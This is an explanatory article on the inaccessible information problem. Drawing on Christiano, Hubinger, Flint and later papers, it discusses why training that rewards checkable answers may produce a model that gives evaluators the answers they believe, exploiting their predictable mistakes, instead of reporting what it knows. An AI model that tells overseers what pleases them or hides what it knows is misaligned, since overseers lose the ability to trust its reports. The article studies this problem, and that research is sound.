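# The inaccessible information problem in training AI systems

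## What training can reward and what a model may learn besides

The inaccessible information problem is a difficulty in training artificial intelligence (AI) systems to tell people what the systems know. A system trained to predict events or to act well may learn facts about the world that no person can check. Developers train such systems by rewarding good answers, but they cannot reliably reward true answers if they cannot tell which answers are true.

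The term "inaccessible information" comes from Paul Christiano's blog post *Inaccessible Information* (3 June 2020). Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Filan (2021), he did a doctorate in learning theory, came to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. He offered the post more as clarification and framing than as new ideas. He thought it "very plausible" that AI systems would build up important inaccessible knowledge, and that this might be a central feature of the alignment problem.

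The problem has two parts. The first is how to get honest answers, meaning answers that report what the model has worked out, whether or not it is correct. Christiano argued that training might instead produce a model that gives whichever answer it predicts will score best. The second is that, without honest answers, people who can use only what they can check may fall behind AI systems that plan with everything they have learned. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, described a tension in that developers know how to train on information accessible to them but want models that use the rest.

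### How training finds a model

In AI, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or the first half of a sentence into a guess at the next word. Most current models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. The weights are the model's parameters, and nobody writes them by hand. A training algorithm runs the model on examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over many repetitions, the network also forms internal representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for features of the input. In an image model, for example, the early layers may detect edges while deeper layers respond to faces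 or objects.

A loss L(x, y) is a number that scores a model's answer y to a question x, low for a good answer and high for a bad one. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) reduces training to three steps: define a wide space of candidates, set up a way of evaluating any one of them, and search the space for a candidate that the evaluation ranks highly. This approach is attractive because people often find it easier to recognise a good solution than to design one. Flint's example is a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which nobody knew how to write from first principles even though anyone can label the pictures.

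Developers care mostly about how a model performs on inputs that were not among its training examples. A model that does well on those inputs generalizes, and a low training loss does not guarantee this. For example, the line y = x and the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. If the three points are the training examples, both have a training loss of zero, so an algorithm that returns one of them must have selected it on some other basis. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well its inductive bias.

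Large networks can fit their training data equally well in many different ways. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones. Networks that flexible could have fitted the real labels in countless ways that fail on new images, so their success must depend partly on which solution the training algorithm finds.

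That bias is usually explained as a preference for simplicity. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the behaviour of neural networks by a very flexible space of solutions and a soft preference for simpler ones that agree with the data. Christiano likewise asks what else "the simplest model" that gives some set of correct answers would do. The idea is contested. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language chosen to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects such simplicity with success on new data. The preference can also do harm. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) gives the example of shortcut learning, in which a network learns to rely on an easy cue that matches the right answer in the training data. The argument about inaccessible information therefore uses "simplest"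 as a proxy for "what training tends to find", and conclusions that depend on the word are only as reliable as that proxy.

### What a score can depend on

Training requires an evaluator, a person or process that assigns the loss or reward. When developers train a model to predict text, the evaluator is a program that compares the model's guess with the word that came next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge outputs and the model receives reward for the ones they prefer. For mathematics and computer code, the evaluator is often a program that checks the answer, for instance by running the code. In each case the evaluator can use only the question, the answer and whatever else it has observed.

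Training cannot reliably reward the truth about facts that do not affect what the evaluator observes. Suppose Alice is content in one situation and miserable but hiding it in another, and the two look exactly alike to the evaluator. The evaluator asks the model, "Is Alice content?" The answer "yes" must earn the same score in both situations, and so must "no". If the scoring rule favors "yes", it rewards a falsehood when Alice is hiding her misery. If it favors "no", it rewards a falsehood when she is content. If it scores them equally, it gives the model no reason to prefer the truth. Refining the rule does not help, and gathering more evidence helps only with the facts that evidence reveals.

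An evaluator that reads only a model's answers also cannot tell why the model gave them, so two models that give the same answers for different reasons receive the same score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem, that no feedback strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training.

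A model may still report hidden facts accurately. Its good behavior on checkable questions might carry over to uncheckable ones, just as an image classifier can generalize to new photographs. But the score doesn't directly reward this, so whether it happens depends on inductive bias.

### What Alice says and what Alice thinks

Christiano's first example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Training it is straightforward in principle, because the evaluator can compare each prediction with what Alice then says.

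A model trained to predict Alice's words will do better if it tracks her thoughts, because her thoughts cause her words. If she says "fine, thanks" while seething at a colleague, a model that tracks her anger will predict her next curt remark better than one that takes "fine" at face value. The training algorithm therefore tends to strengthen whatever internal activity tracks the anger, although the evaluator never scores a statement about anger and may not know that Alice is angry. Given enough data, the model could develop a detailed representation of her thinking as part of its world-model, which is its internal representation of how things are and how they change.

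A model trained to produce Alice's next words has no particular reason to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" If the question comes up in a conversation, the model will give what Alice would say if someone asked her, which may well be "nothing much". Christiano notes that a patient questioner might still infer a good deal of what the model knows by asking what Alice would say under various other conditions. A direct report needs extra machinery that turns the model's internal representation into a description people can understand. He calls this the "last mile", since the model may already have done nearly all the work of finding out what Alice thinks and still lack the part that would output it.

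Developers could also try to train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts by scoring its answers. To do that, they need an evaluator who can tell a correct account of her thoughts from an incorrect one. They could check the answers against Alice's own testimony, but that would reward the model for predicting what she says, which may not match what she thinks.

Christiano puts "knows" in quotation marks when he first applies it to a model. In this debate, saying that a model knows something means that it represents the information and uses it to produce its outputs. This definition assumes no theory of belief, and the model need not be conscious or able to put the information into words. Representing the information is not enough, because researchers may be able to recover a fact from a network's internal activity even though the network does not use it. Such a fact played no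 part in the prediction they wanted to understand.

### Predicting the planets without Newton

Flint restated the problem with an example from astronomy, set in a world that has machine learning but has never had Newton. Astronomers record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately far into the future. Flint presumed that the network had "in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics", since Newton's laws are surely the most compact way to make such predictions. The astronomers cannot read those laws off millions or billions of weights, so they train the network to accompany each prediction with a description in ordinary language of what is really going on.

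The astronomers can score the network's predictions against the sky, but they have no correct description to score its descriptions against. If they had one, they would not need the network. The best they can do is reward descriptions that are short and seem plausible to them, so the network learns to produce such descriptions whether or not they are correct. Astronomers brought up on crystalline spheres might prefer an account with spheres to one in which the sun pulls on the planets across empty space. Flint extended the example into a general argument against building AI by search and evaluation alone.

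One commenter on Flint's post rejected the premise that a network that predicts the planets' positions has learned the laws of gravity. People predicted the positions of the stars long before Newton, using models that did not include his mechanics, and a network might do the same with the planets. Its accuracy would then be no evidence that it had found those laws, and it might contain no such knowledge to extract.

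Five years later Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built something very like Flint's network. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On systems it had not seen, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already worked with forces should have learned this quickly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the predictions, they found a different and nonsensical law for each of five samples of simulated galaxies, and in three of the five the force did not depend on distance at all. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities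 yielded Newton's law every time. They concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. In the board game Othello, networks that could predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so the networks had kept about as much of the board as the training task required.

This favours the commenter, but the result depends a good deal on how one builds the network. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed how positions entered a similar transformer, added noise to its training inputs, and varied how many past positions it received. When it received 100, its internal activity encoded the geometry of the orbit, Kepler's ellipse, almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, it encoded the force better (about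 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The version that received 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, so a developer who selected for accuracy alone would have chosen the model that encoded the ellipse better than the force.

Liu and colleagues measured what they could recover from the network's activity, which is weaker evidence about what the network uses. They concede that the network does not output Newton's equations, even when force can be recovered from its activity. They also concede that their method finds only quantities researchers already know to look for, and Flint's astronomers would not have known to look for force.

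The objection therefore refutes Flint's presumption about Newton but doesn't affect his point about reward. If anything, it brings the example closer to what worried Christiano. He did not expect much trouble from scientific hypotheses, because they are usually extremely simple. He was more afraid of knowledge that resembles intuition, such as a person's sense that Alice dislikes them or that some piece of code will be hard to maintain, where the only justification is that many similar impressions have proved right in the past. A network that predicts orbits from a patchwork of rules of thumb is in a similar position. It has no law of motion to report, but a reward for short, plausible explanations would push it to supply one anyway.

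## Defining accessible and inaccessible information

People can check what Alice says but not what she thinks. But much of what they want to learn from a model is harder to classify as accessible or inaccessible. Christiano gave an informal definition in which information can become accessible in two ways, through direct checking or through transfer.

A claim is accessible through direct checking if people can check it themselves using other information that is already accessible. Checking can take anywhere from a minute to years, but Christiano asked only whether anyone can test the claim even once during training.

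Transfer occurs when a model trained to answer one kind of question correctly also answers another kind correctly, without being trained on the second kind. Christiano counts information Y as accessible if the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides Y. For example, suppose a model is trained to predict what will happen over the next minute, hour or day. If the simplest such model were an accurate simulation of physics, it might also make correct predictions a month or a year ahead.

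Information is accessible if it belongs to the smallest set closed under these two mechanisms, and inaccessible otherwise. A set is closed if applying the mechanisms to its members never produces anything outside it.

For example, suppose a gardener starts with only a thermometer. The set includes the daily readings, which she can see, and claims about a week's average, which she can calculate from them. She then trains a model to predict the next day's reading. If the simplest model that does this also predicts the next thirty readings correctly, those readings enter the set by transfer. She can use them to check whether the thermometer will show frost during the month. She continues until neither mechanism adds anything. Whether the thermometer reads two degrees too high remains outside the set, because everything in the set is a reading or follows from readings. A second thermometer would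 only let her check whether the two agree.

The definition needs the word "smallest" because the set of all information is also closed, and using that set would make everything count as accessible. The word also excludes claims that support only each other. Suppose an investor could check a company's accounts if she knew its auditor was honest, and could check the auditor's honesty if she knew the accounts were correct. A closed set can contain both claims, but the smallest one contains neither, because she can't check either claim without first knowing the other.

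### Where checking and transfer fail

Christiano listed ten pairs of questions, each with a candidate for accessible information and a candidate for inaccessible information. One pair contrasts what a financial statement says with how much money the account holder really has. Anyone can read the statement, but how much money she has depends on who controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend it. She can test this by spending some, but the test covers only that sum on that day. Transfer from a model that has learned to predict statements doesn't help much either, because if a fraudster empties the account and forges the figures, the model will predict the forged figures.

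In another pair, a user can see what is on her computer screen but wants to know whether an intruder has compromised the computer. She cannot reliably check on the computer itself, because an intruder who controls it can also control what it displays. She could examine the disk on a second computer, but then she would need to know that the second computer has not been compromised. A model that predicts what she will see on the screen will predict a normal display if that is what the intruder shows her.

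An argument's persuasiveness is accessible information because a judge can report whether they were convinced. Its correctness is also accessible if the judge can verify every step. If the judge can't verify some step, a model trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to predict those verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

People can directly check answers well beyond what they could find out alone. Searching by hand for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is tedious, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A program can verify a formal proof line by line even if no mathematician could have found it. A valid proof shows that the theorem is true, so the theorem is accessible, although whatever led a model to try that line of proof may not be.

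The questions "What will happen tomorrow?" and "What will happen in a year?" differ from the other pairs because their answers take the same form. The longer forecast can't be checked directly, but only because the outcome arrives after training has ended. Getting good long-term forecasts therefore depends on whether training on short-term ones transfers. Christiano called this transfer "kind of dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

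For a fifty-year forecast, the answer probably depends on the subject. Astronomers calculate the date of a solar eclipse fifty years away the same way they calculate the date of the next one, and they can test the calculation on records of past eclipses. But an election fifty years away may involve parties that do not exist yet, and a model could predict next month's polls very well from voting habits that will not last. Short-term accuracy alone does not show whether a model will transfer. For example, a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated solar systems predicted planets' next positions almost perfectly but did badly on the forces between them.

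Some of the information Christiano suggests is inaccessible may be accessible. One of his examples is hard-to-observe damage in a machine component. Engineers can check for this damage by cutting the component open, although that ruins it. If they cut open a few hundred components and train a model to predict the damage from outside measurements, the model may also be right about components they leave whole. The damage would then be accessible by transfer. Whether information is accessible therefore depends on what the evaluator can do as well as on the question.

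Experiments also make some counterfactual claims accessible. Suppose that each morning a model predicts what Alice will order if the café has coffee and what she will order if it has none. The experimenter then tosses a coin to decide whether to hide the coffee. The experimenter can check only one prediction each morning, but the model must make both before the toss, so over many mornings it will lose reward if it is wrong about either condition. Christiano noted that this works only for conditions the experimenter can create. No experimenter can change where Alice grew up, so a claim about what she would have become in another country could be accessible only by transfer.

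### The last mile

People want temperatures from a weather model, and one that transfers to longer forecasts already produces them. A model of Alice's speech still lacks the "last mile", the machinery that would put her thoughts into words, and Christiano thought transfer was unlikely to provide this machinery.

He writes M for a model that reports only accessible facts, and M* for a related model that uses all of M's machinery and also explains what is going on in Alice's head. M* must by definition be at least somewhat more complex than M, because if the simplest model that predicted her words also described her thoughts correctly, her thoughts would be accessible by transfer.

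The extra part that puts Alice's thoughts into words may be small. Suppose describing M takes a billion bits and describing this part takes another million. Including it would make the model only 0.1 percent longer, but the simplest model that predicts her words still leaves it out because it does not improve the predictions.

One commenter on Christiano's post suggested training the missing part separately. Researchers would choose a hidden fact, construct a situation in which it holds, run M on it, and train a second model to recover the fact from what M produces. The commenter compared this to experiments in which neuroscientists train a model to work out what an animal sees from the activity of its brain cells. The researchers could score the second model because they chose the facts. But they cannot choose Alice's real thoughts, so they would still be relying on the second model to generalize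 beyond the cases they arranged.

### Whether people can trust an answer obtained by transfer

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected to the second mechanism. The simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly might follow what Christiano calls the instrumental policy of giving whatever answer it predicts will get the lowest loss. Its answers to uncheckable questions could then be false or misleading. Hubinger concluded that uncheckable information obtained by transfer has all the problems Christiano described for inaccessible information.

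Christiano replied that he meant only correct transfer. Neptune's weight is accessible if a model that generalizes from checkable questions reports it correctly, but not if the model says that Neptune weighs 100 kg. He then revised this twice, first to require that the model's answers give real evidence about the weight, and then to require that this evidence itself be accessible. He offered the revisions to illustrate why accessibility was hard to define formally. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter likewise requires that the model "would successfully transfer".

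Christiano also sketched a version that he described as more formal but less correct. It treats a piece of information as a function f that assigns a value to every possible world, meaning every way things might be. "The weight of Neptune" has the value 100 kg in a world where Neptune weighs 100 kg, and about 10²⁶ kg in the real world, w₀. A function f* is accessible if it meets either of these conditions:

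- People can check a claimed value of f*, with the help of oracles (imaginary devices that always answer correctly) for other accessible functions.
- People can find an encoding R, which turns functions into inputs such as written questions, and an input r* that together pass the following test. Let g be the simplest function for which g(R(f)) = f(w₀) for every accessible f. Then g(r*) = f*(w₀).

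g represents the simplest model that answers every accessible question correctly. The second condition requires some input that makes this model output the true value of f*.

Taken literally, that condition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose there are three people in a locked room and a stool in plain view has three legs. If r* is the question "How many legs does the stool have?", then g outputs 3, and the number of people counts as accessible only because the two numbers happen to match. One fix is to require the same r* to produce the right answer across many possible worlds. In a world with four people in the room, the stool still has three legs, so r* would produce the wrong answer. This is closer to Christiano's requirement that the answers give real evidence.

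The sketch also changes the original definition, under which Y was accessible if the simplest model that provided *some* accessible information also provided Y. In the sketch, the model must fit *all* accessible information. For example, suppose the only facts are the values of a quantity at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 0, 1, 2, 9 and 4. People can check only the first three, and the simplest model is the lowest-degree polynomial that fits. The line y = x fits the first three values and is also right at x = 4, but it is wrong at x = 3. Under the original wording, the accessible values are therefore those at 0, 1, 2 and 4.

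Under the sketch, that set is closed, but so is the set of values at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The simplest curve through those four points gives 28 at x = 4, which is wrong, so transfer adds nothing. Neither set contains the other, and the three values they share do not form a closed set, so there is no smallest closed set. The original wording avoids this problem but counts lucky guesses as accessible, since a model that fits some odd selection of accessible facts may happen to be right about an unrelated one.

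Hubinger said that Christiano's reply made sense but doubted that accessibility by transfer would then be very useful. If people cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer, they have no reason to trust an answer even when it is right. He argued that the information is still inaccessible to them in that sense. Some developers might rely on transfer anyway and hope that it is correct. This would favor those whose values happened to transfer correctly, but Hubinger saw no particular reason for people to expect that their own values would.

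*Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later post, defines inaccessible information in terms of trust, as roughly anything a model knows that an outside agent cannot reliably learn. If people cannot check a claim themselves, they can still have it checked if they can build a trusted model to do so. For example, they might extend a trusted short-term weather forecaster to test a long-term hurricane forecaster. But that extension is itself transfer, so they need a reason to trust it too.

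They could hold back some checkable questions during training and test the model on those. This would catch a model that had merely memorized its training answers, but not one that followed the instrumental policy competently, because that model would also answer checkable questions correctly.

The exchange left open whether "accessible" should mean that a model's answer is correct or that people have good reason to rely on it. An AI system can plan successfully with a correct belief even if nobody can tell it is correct, but people need a reason to trust the system's report when deciding whether to act on it. Shah thought the idea of inaccessible information was important but "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thought about alignment in terms of approximating what a human would say after thinking for a long time, and he noticed that this assumes human reasoning transfers well to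 long periods.

### Questions with no single answer

Another objection is that some supposedly inaccessible facts may not exist. One commenter on Christiano's post distinguished information that is hard to get from questions that have no unique answer. The commenter suggested that if it is really impossible to tell what Alice is thinking, people should doubt that there is one correct description of her thoughts, and should want an AI that gives a relevant and useful description. Another commenter noted that an honest speaker still has to choose which true statements to make, how precise to be and what caveats to add.

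This worry is reasonable for Alice's thoughts, but much less so for the compromised computer, which an intruder either controls or does not. Even with Alice, some descriptions are wrong. If she is seething at a colleague, "nothing much" is a bad answer on any sensible account of thoughts. People can also ask something narrower, such as whether she has decided to resign. If a question really has no answer, Christiano's formal sketch does not apply, because f* has no value in the real world for the model to match.

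A commenter on *Introduction to inaccessible information* raised another concern about the examples, which is that people cannot name what they are missing if the information does not fit human ways of understanding the world. Naming it already assumes that the model represents what they have in mind. The examples in Christiano's list may therefore be among the easier cases, since people can at least put those questions into words.

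### What the term does not mean

Christiano's definition of inaccessible information applies whether or not a model has the information. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died is inaccessible because nobody can check it and no model is likely to get it right by transfer. But no model has this information either, so it can't be extracted. The problem of getting honest answers concerns inaccessible information that a model does have.

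Facts that are expensive to check are still accessible. Suppose checking an answer costs $100 and a model gives 100,000 answers. Checking them all would cost $10 million, but checking a random 1 percent would cost $100,000. If the model can't predict which answers the evaluator will check, every false answer risks a penalty. Random checks don't create that risk for false answers about facts that nobody can check at any price.

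A secret that developers train a model to keep is also accessible to those developers, since they know the right answer and can score the model against it. But *Introduction to inaccessible information* points out that if a model becomes deceptive without anyone intending it and can evade every test for deception, the fact that it is deceptive is inaccessible.

Inaccessible information is also different from a representation that people cannot interpret. A network that classifies cats and dogs may be impossible to understand from its weights, but anyone can check its labels. Conversely, an engineer might understand every term in a simple formula that estimates hidden damage but be unable to check whether the estimate is right. The two problems often occur together, since understanding how a model works is one way to find out what information it contains. For this reason, *Introduction to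 inaccessible information* predicts that more transparent models will generally contain less inaccessible information.

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy restated the distinction in terms of training. In her version, information that an AI holds is accessible if developers have a straightforward training method that would reward the AI for reporting it reliably and accurately. This definition excludes facts that no AI has, such as how many hairs Caesar had. It also excludes lucky transfer, because the reporting must be reliable.

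Kosoy's version also makes accessibility depend on which training methods people have. If someone invented a straightforward way to get accurate reports of Alice's thoughts, those thoughts would become accessible in Kosoy's sense even if nobody could check the reports. Christiano's definition does not rule out such a method. Despite the name, Christiano wrote that readers should not yet be convinced that inaccessible information was out of reach. Training could favor M* over M by rewarding consistent and plausible answers about Alice's thoughts, because M gives no such answers. He was more worried that the same training would reward a model that followed the instrumental policy.

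## Why training may favour answers that please over answers that are honest

Christiano compares three models that have the same knowledge of the world but answer questions differently. Suppose Alice has taken over a project at work, and developers want a model to tell them whether she is happy about it. Model M, which reports only accessible facts, predicts what Alice will say next but does not describe how she feels. Model M* also puts its representation of her feelings into words, following the intended policy of reporting what it believes. The third model, which Christiano called BAD, follows the instrumental policy of giving whatever answer it predicts will get the lowest loss. In effect, it gives the answer it expects will most please the person scoring it.

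| Question and situation | M | M* | BAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will Alice say when her manager asks how it is going? | "Fine, thanks" | "Fine, thanks" | "Fine, thanks" |
| Is Alice happy? (She is not, and the evaluator can tell.) | No description of her feelings | "No" | "No" |
| Is Alice happy? (She is not, but the evaluator thinks she is.) | No description of her feelings | "No" | "Yes" |

Developers can tell M from M* by their answers, since M neither describes Alice's feelings nor invents convincing stories about them. Inventing a consistent story also takes extra machinery. A loss that rewards plausible and consistent answers about her feelings will therefore penalize M.

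The same loss does not penalize BAD, which gives the answers it predicts the evaluator will find plausible. If the model's beliefs are correct, M* and BAD disagree only when the evaluator is mistaken or cannot tell which answer is right, and in those cases BAD's answer scores at least as well.

### Three premises

The argument that training may produce BAD rests on three premises:

1. The loss is accessible. Developers calculate it for the answers they score, so a model can learn to predict it just as it learns to predict anything else they can check.
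2. The model understands its training well enough to predict which answers will get a low loss.
3. The instrumental policy can reuse parts that the model already has, while honest reporting needs a translator that turns the model's beliefs into human language.

If the model can predict the loss, BAD should score about as well as M* or better, because it can give M*'s answer whenever that answer would score best. Suppose the model's predictions are never off by more than ε. BAD chooses the answer with the lowest predicted loss, so its actual loss can exceed M*'s by at most 2ε. Its answer may score up to ε worse than predicted, and M*'s answer may score up to ε better. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1, BAD's loss is at most 0.02 higher than M*'s when predictions are within 0.01, but could be as much as 0.8 higher when they may be off by 0.4.

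A loss can be accessible to developers without being predictable. For example, if developers toss a coin to decide whether to check each answer, they can see how it lands, but no model can predict the result. BAD therefore can't predict which answers will be checked, but it can still choose the answer with the lowest average loss.

BAD also needs a way to find good answers. For a yes-or-no question, it can predict the loss for each answer and compare the two. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ hundred-word sequences, too many to try, so it needs some method of proposing good candidates. If the evaluator asks many related questions, its answers also have to be consistent with each other. Christiano acknowledged both complications, and added that people are not very good at lying. He still thought the basic idea was "pretty solid", since a good enough model of accessible information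 could be turned into one that passes whatever checks developers devise. He also called the argument "pretty informal" and thought there was a reasonable chance that someone would find a solution in one of its gaps.

### When the evaluator makes no mistakes

Suppose developers train only on questions that people can answer reliably, and the evaluator scores every answer correctly. The true answer then always gets the lowest loss. If the model's beliefs about these questions are also correct, M* and BAD give the same answers and get the same loss. The loss therefore favours neither, and the training algorithm's inductive bias determines which one it produces. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, likens this to a coin flip. Friedl and colleagues later proved a related result, that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training,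 a risk remains if it would make mistakes in some other situation.

The difference matters once people ask questions they could not have answered themselves. In 2021 Christiano described a model that takes in video from the past few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Suppose the model predicts that someone will blackmail her tomorrow. M* will report the blackmail if someone asks. BAD will give the answer that the people who write the training answers would give, so if the blackmailer has fooled them, it will leave the blackmail out.

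Which of the two would training find? Hubinger worked on this question with Christiano, and his *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes both models as nearly the same program. Each builds a world-model from its input and deduces statements from it. They differ only in the last step:

- The honest program translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer among the statements it has deduced, and translates that answer back.
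- The other program searches for a deduced statement of the form "the person answers *a* to question *q*" and outputs *a*. It can treat the question as a string of characters, without working out what it means.

Both programs contain the same world-model and deductions, so they differ in length only in the last step, which can use anything already in the world-model. Christiano expected the honest program's last step to be longer because, at least naively, a translator has to contain the meaning of natural language, which is too detailed for a short rule to capture. The instrumental policy only has to point to the part of the world-model that predicts what answer will go into the training set.

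He illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose the world-model takes a trillion bits to describe, the last step of the instrumental policy takes 1,000 bits, and the last step of the intended policy takes 10,000. M* is then 9,000 bits longer than BAD, which is less than a millionth of one percent of either model's length. But if each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a model, training is 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times (a 2,710-digit number) as likely to find BAD as M*.

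These figures are not measurements of any network. One commenter objected that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts a network's weights in small steps and does not choose among models by counting bits. Christiano's calculation assumes that the training algorithm strictly favors short descriptions. Its conclusion is also easy to reverse, since the same reasoning would favor M* if the translator took only 500 bits.

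### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

The instrumental policy has a clearer advantage if the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes that the model can predict. Suppose a model can correctly answer all of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator misjudges 30 of them. Those 30 are about whether a room contains more than four chairs, and she overlooks a fifth chair behind a table. The model has inferred that the fifth chair is there and has learned that she overlooks hidden chairs.

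Suppose the evaluator is mistaken about 30 of 1,000 questions. M* always gives the true answer, so she marks 970 of its answers correct. BAD always gives the answer she believes, so she marks all 1,000 correct. The scores therefore favor BAD, whatever the training algorithm's inductive bias. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a single wrong label. Once the AI detects the mistake, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, but the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

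Only mistakes that the model can predict have this effect. If the evaluator pressed the wrong button at random 30 times, BAD could not predict when, so its best choice would be to give the true answer every time, and both models would score 970. Mistakes that the model shares with the evaluator do not make the policies answer differently either. If the model does not know about the fifth chair, M* and BAD both say there are only four.

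Developers can leave out questions that the evaluator finds difficult, but this may not remove every mistake. Suppose she sets aside the 200 of the 1,000 questions she is unsure of, including 25 of the 30 she would misjudge. BAD now scores 800 out of 800 and M* scores 795. She is confident about the other five she misjudges, so she will not set them aside as difficult.

A strong enough bias toward honesty could outweigh a few mistakes in the training answers. Suppose Christiano's figures were reversed, so that M* is 9,000 bits shorter than BAD, and training chooses the model with the shortest total description. The total counts the model plus a list of the training answers it fails to match. If M* fails to match 30 of 1,000 answers, specifying which ones takes about 190 bits, so its total is still much shorter than BAD's. But if the evaluator keeps misjudging 3 percent of questions, M*'s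 list will exceed 9,000 bits after about 46,000 questions, and BAD will have the shorter total from then on.

This simplified picture of training illustrates Christiano's warning that an instrumental policy with even a small advantage will eventually dominate if the dataset is large enough. Friedl and colleagues proved a stronger version in their own formal setting, showing that learnable mistakes in training make every robustly capable agent dishonest.

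*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) summarises a proof by Lang and colleagues that training on human feedback can reward deceptive behaviour when the people giving the feedback see only part of the situation. It also cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people.

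However, an imperfect evaluator does not always reward pleasing answers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a judge who compares answers from two AI systems and tries to pick the better-informed system. In this model, the better-informed system does best by reporting truthfully, while the other does best by choosing among answers at random and gains nothing by systematically telling the judge what she wants to hear.

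The judge in that model has some imperfect knowledge of the answer, which helps her favor the informed system. Her choice also depends on who is likely to be well informed, so she does not simply reward the answer she already believes. A developer might be able to copy this approach where evaluators know something about the answer. It helps less with a fact like Alice's hidden unhappiness, about which the evaluator may have no evidence.

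### Whether honesty is the simpler rule

Christiano reported in 2021 that he had discussed alignment with machine-learning researchers for seven years. His impression was that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected to find some strategy that would get sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly, even on questions outside their training. He called this "optimism about generalization". Shah described the intuition behind it as the idea that doing one's best to answer correctly seems a simpler rule to learn than predicting what a person would say.

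An honest answer can require a very complicated translation of a model's internal terms into words. For example, if a model represents the world atom by atom, even saying where a diamond is requires consulting an entry for each atom. Astral Codex Ten presents this point as a reply to the argument that honest answers are simpler to produce. According to that argument, a model that already knows where an object is only has to translate a few internal terms into words, while predicting what a person would say about the object seems to require simulating the person's whole train of thought.

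The simulation may also require very little extra machinery. A model that negotiates contracts or predicts Alice's behavior has to represent how people think, and the instrumental policy can reuse that representation. A model that only controls the temperature in a greenhouse may have no detailed representation of people, so predicting the evaluator would require new machinery as well. The case that training favours the instrumental policy is weaker for such a model.

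An honest translator might be able to reuse the same knowledge of people. People use language, so a world-model that includes them must contain a lot of information about what words mean. Hubinger asked whether this would pay for the whole extra cost of the translator and concluded that it "very plausibly" would. He then gave two cases in which it would not:

- The world-model might represent people as networks of neurons. It could then predict what they say, but there might be no easy way to read the meanings of words off the neurons.
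- The world-model might represent people's reasoning directly, along with their mistakes. The simplest way to build a translator from it would then copy the mistakes too, and the result would answer just as the instrumental policy does.

Christiano explored another difficulty in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). An AI system may divide the world up differently from people. For example, it might classify plants without a category for trees. To say honestly how many trees are in a garden, it would need a correspondence between its categories and human ones, and that correspondence could be complicated.

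The AI system could instead predict what a camera in the garden would show, and then work out what a person would conclude from the picture. This is close to what *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the "human simulator". This method gives the right number of trees when the picture is accurate, and the wrong number if someone has tampered with the camera. It could be simpler than honest translation, even in a system that had no other reason to predict people.

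But this route requires a description of how people understand the world, and the correspondence might be shorter than that description. Christiano wrote that his argument "just doesn't feel that solid" and that someone should work through specific examples. The claim that honest reporting needs a longer addition than the instrumental policy is therefore the weakest of the three premises. Neither he nor Hubinger measured the two additions in a real network, and both described conditions under which the translator might need only a short addition.

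Even if the optimists are right about simplicity, their argument only settles the case where M* and BAD score equally. BAD still gains an advantage from each mistake it can predict.

### Whether honesty takes less computation

The instrumental policy may take more computation to run than M*, even if it is short to describe, and Christiano raised this as a possible solution. BAD first works out what is true and then uses that to decide what to say, while M* could stop after the first step and report the result. If honest answers always scored best, a training method that penalized computation would give M* an advantage.

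Christiano saw no clear way to exploit this, because a preference for simple models also helps a model do well on new inputs, and a preference for models that use little computation can work against that. If a model has to multiply pairs of numbers, for example, a program for long multiplication is short and works on pairs that were not in the training set. A table of the training answers may be faster to use, but it is much longer and is useless for any other pair. A developer who selected only for speed might end up with the table. Christiano thought a penalty on computation might still be useful in combination with other methods.

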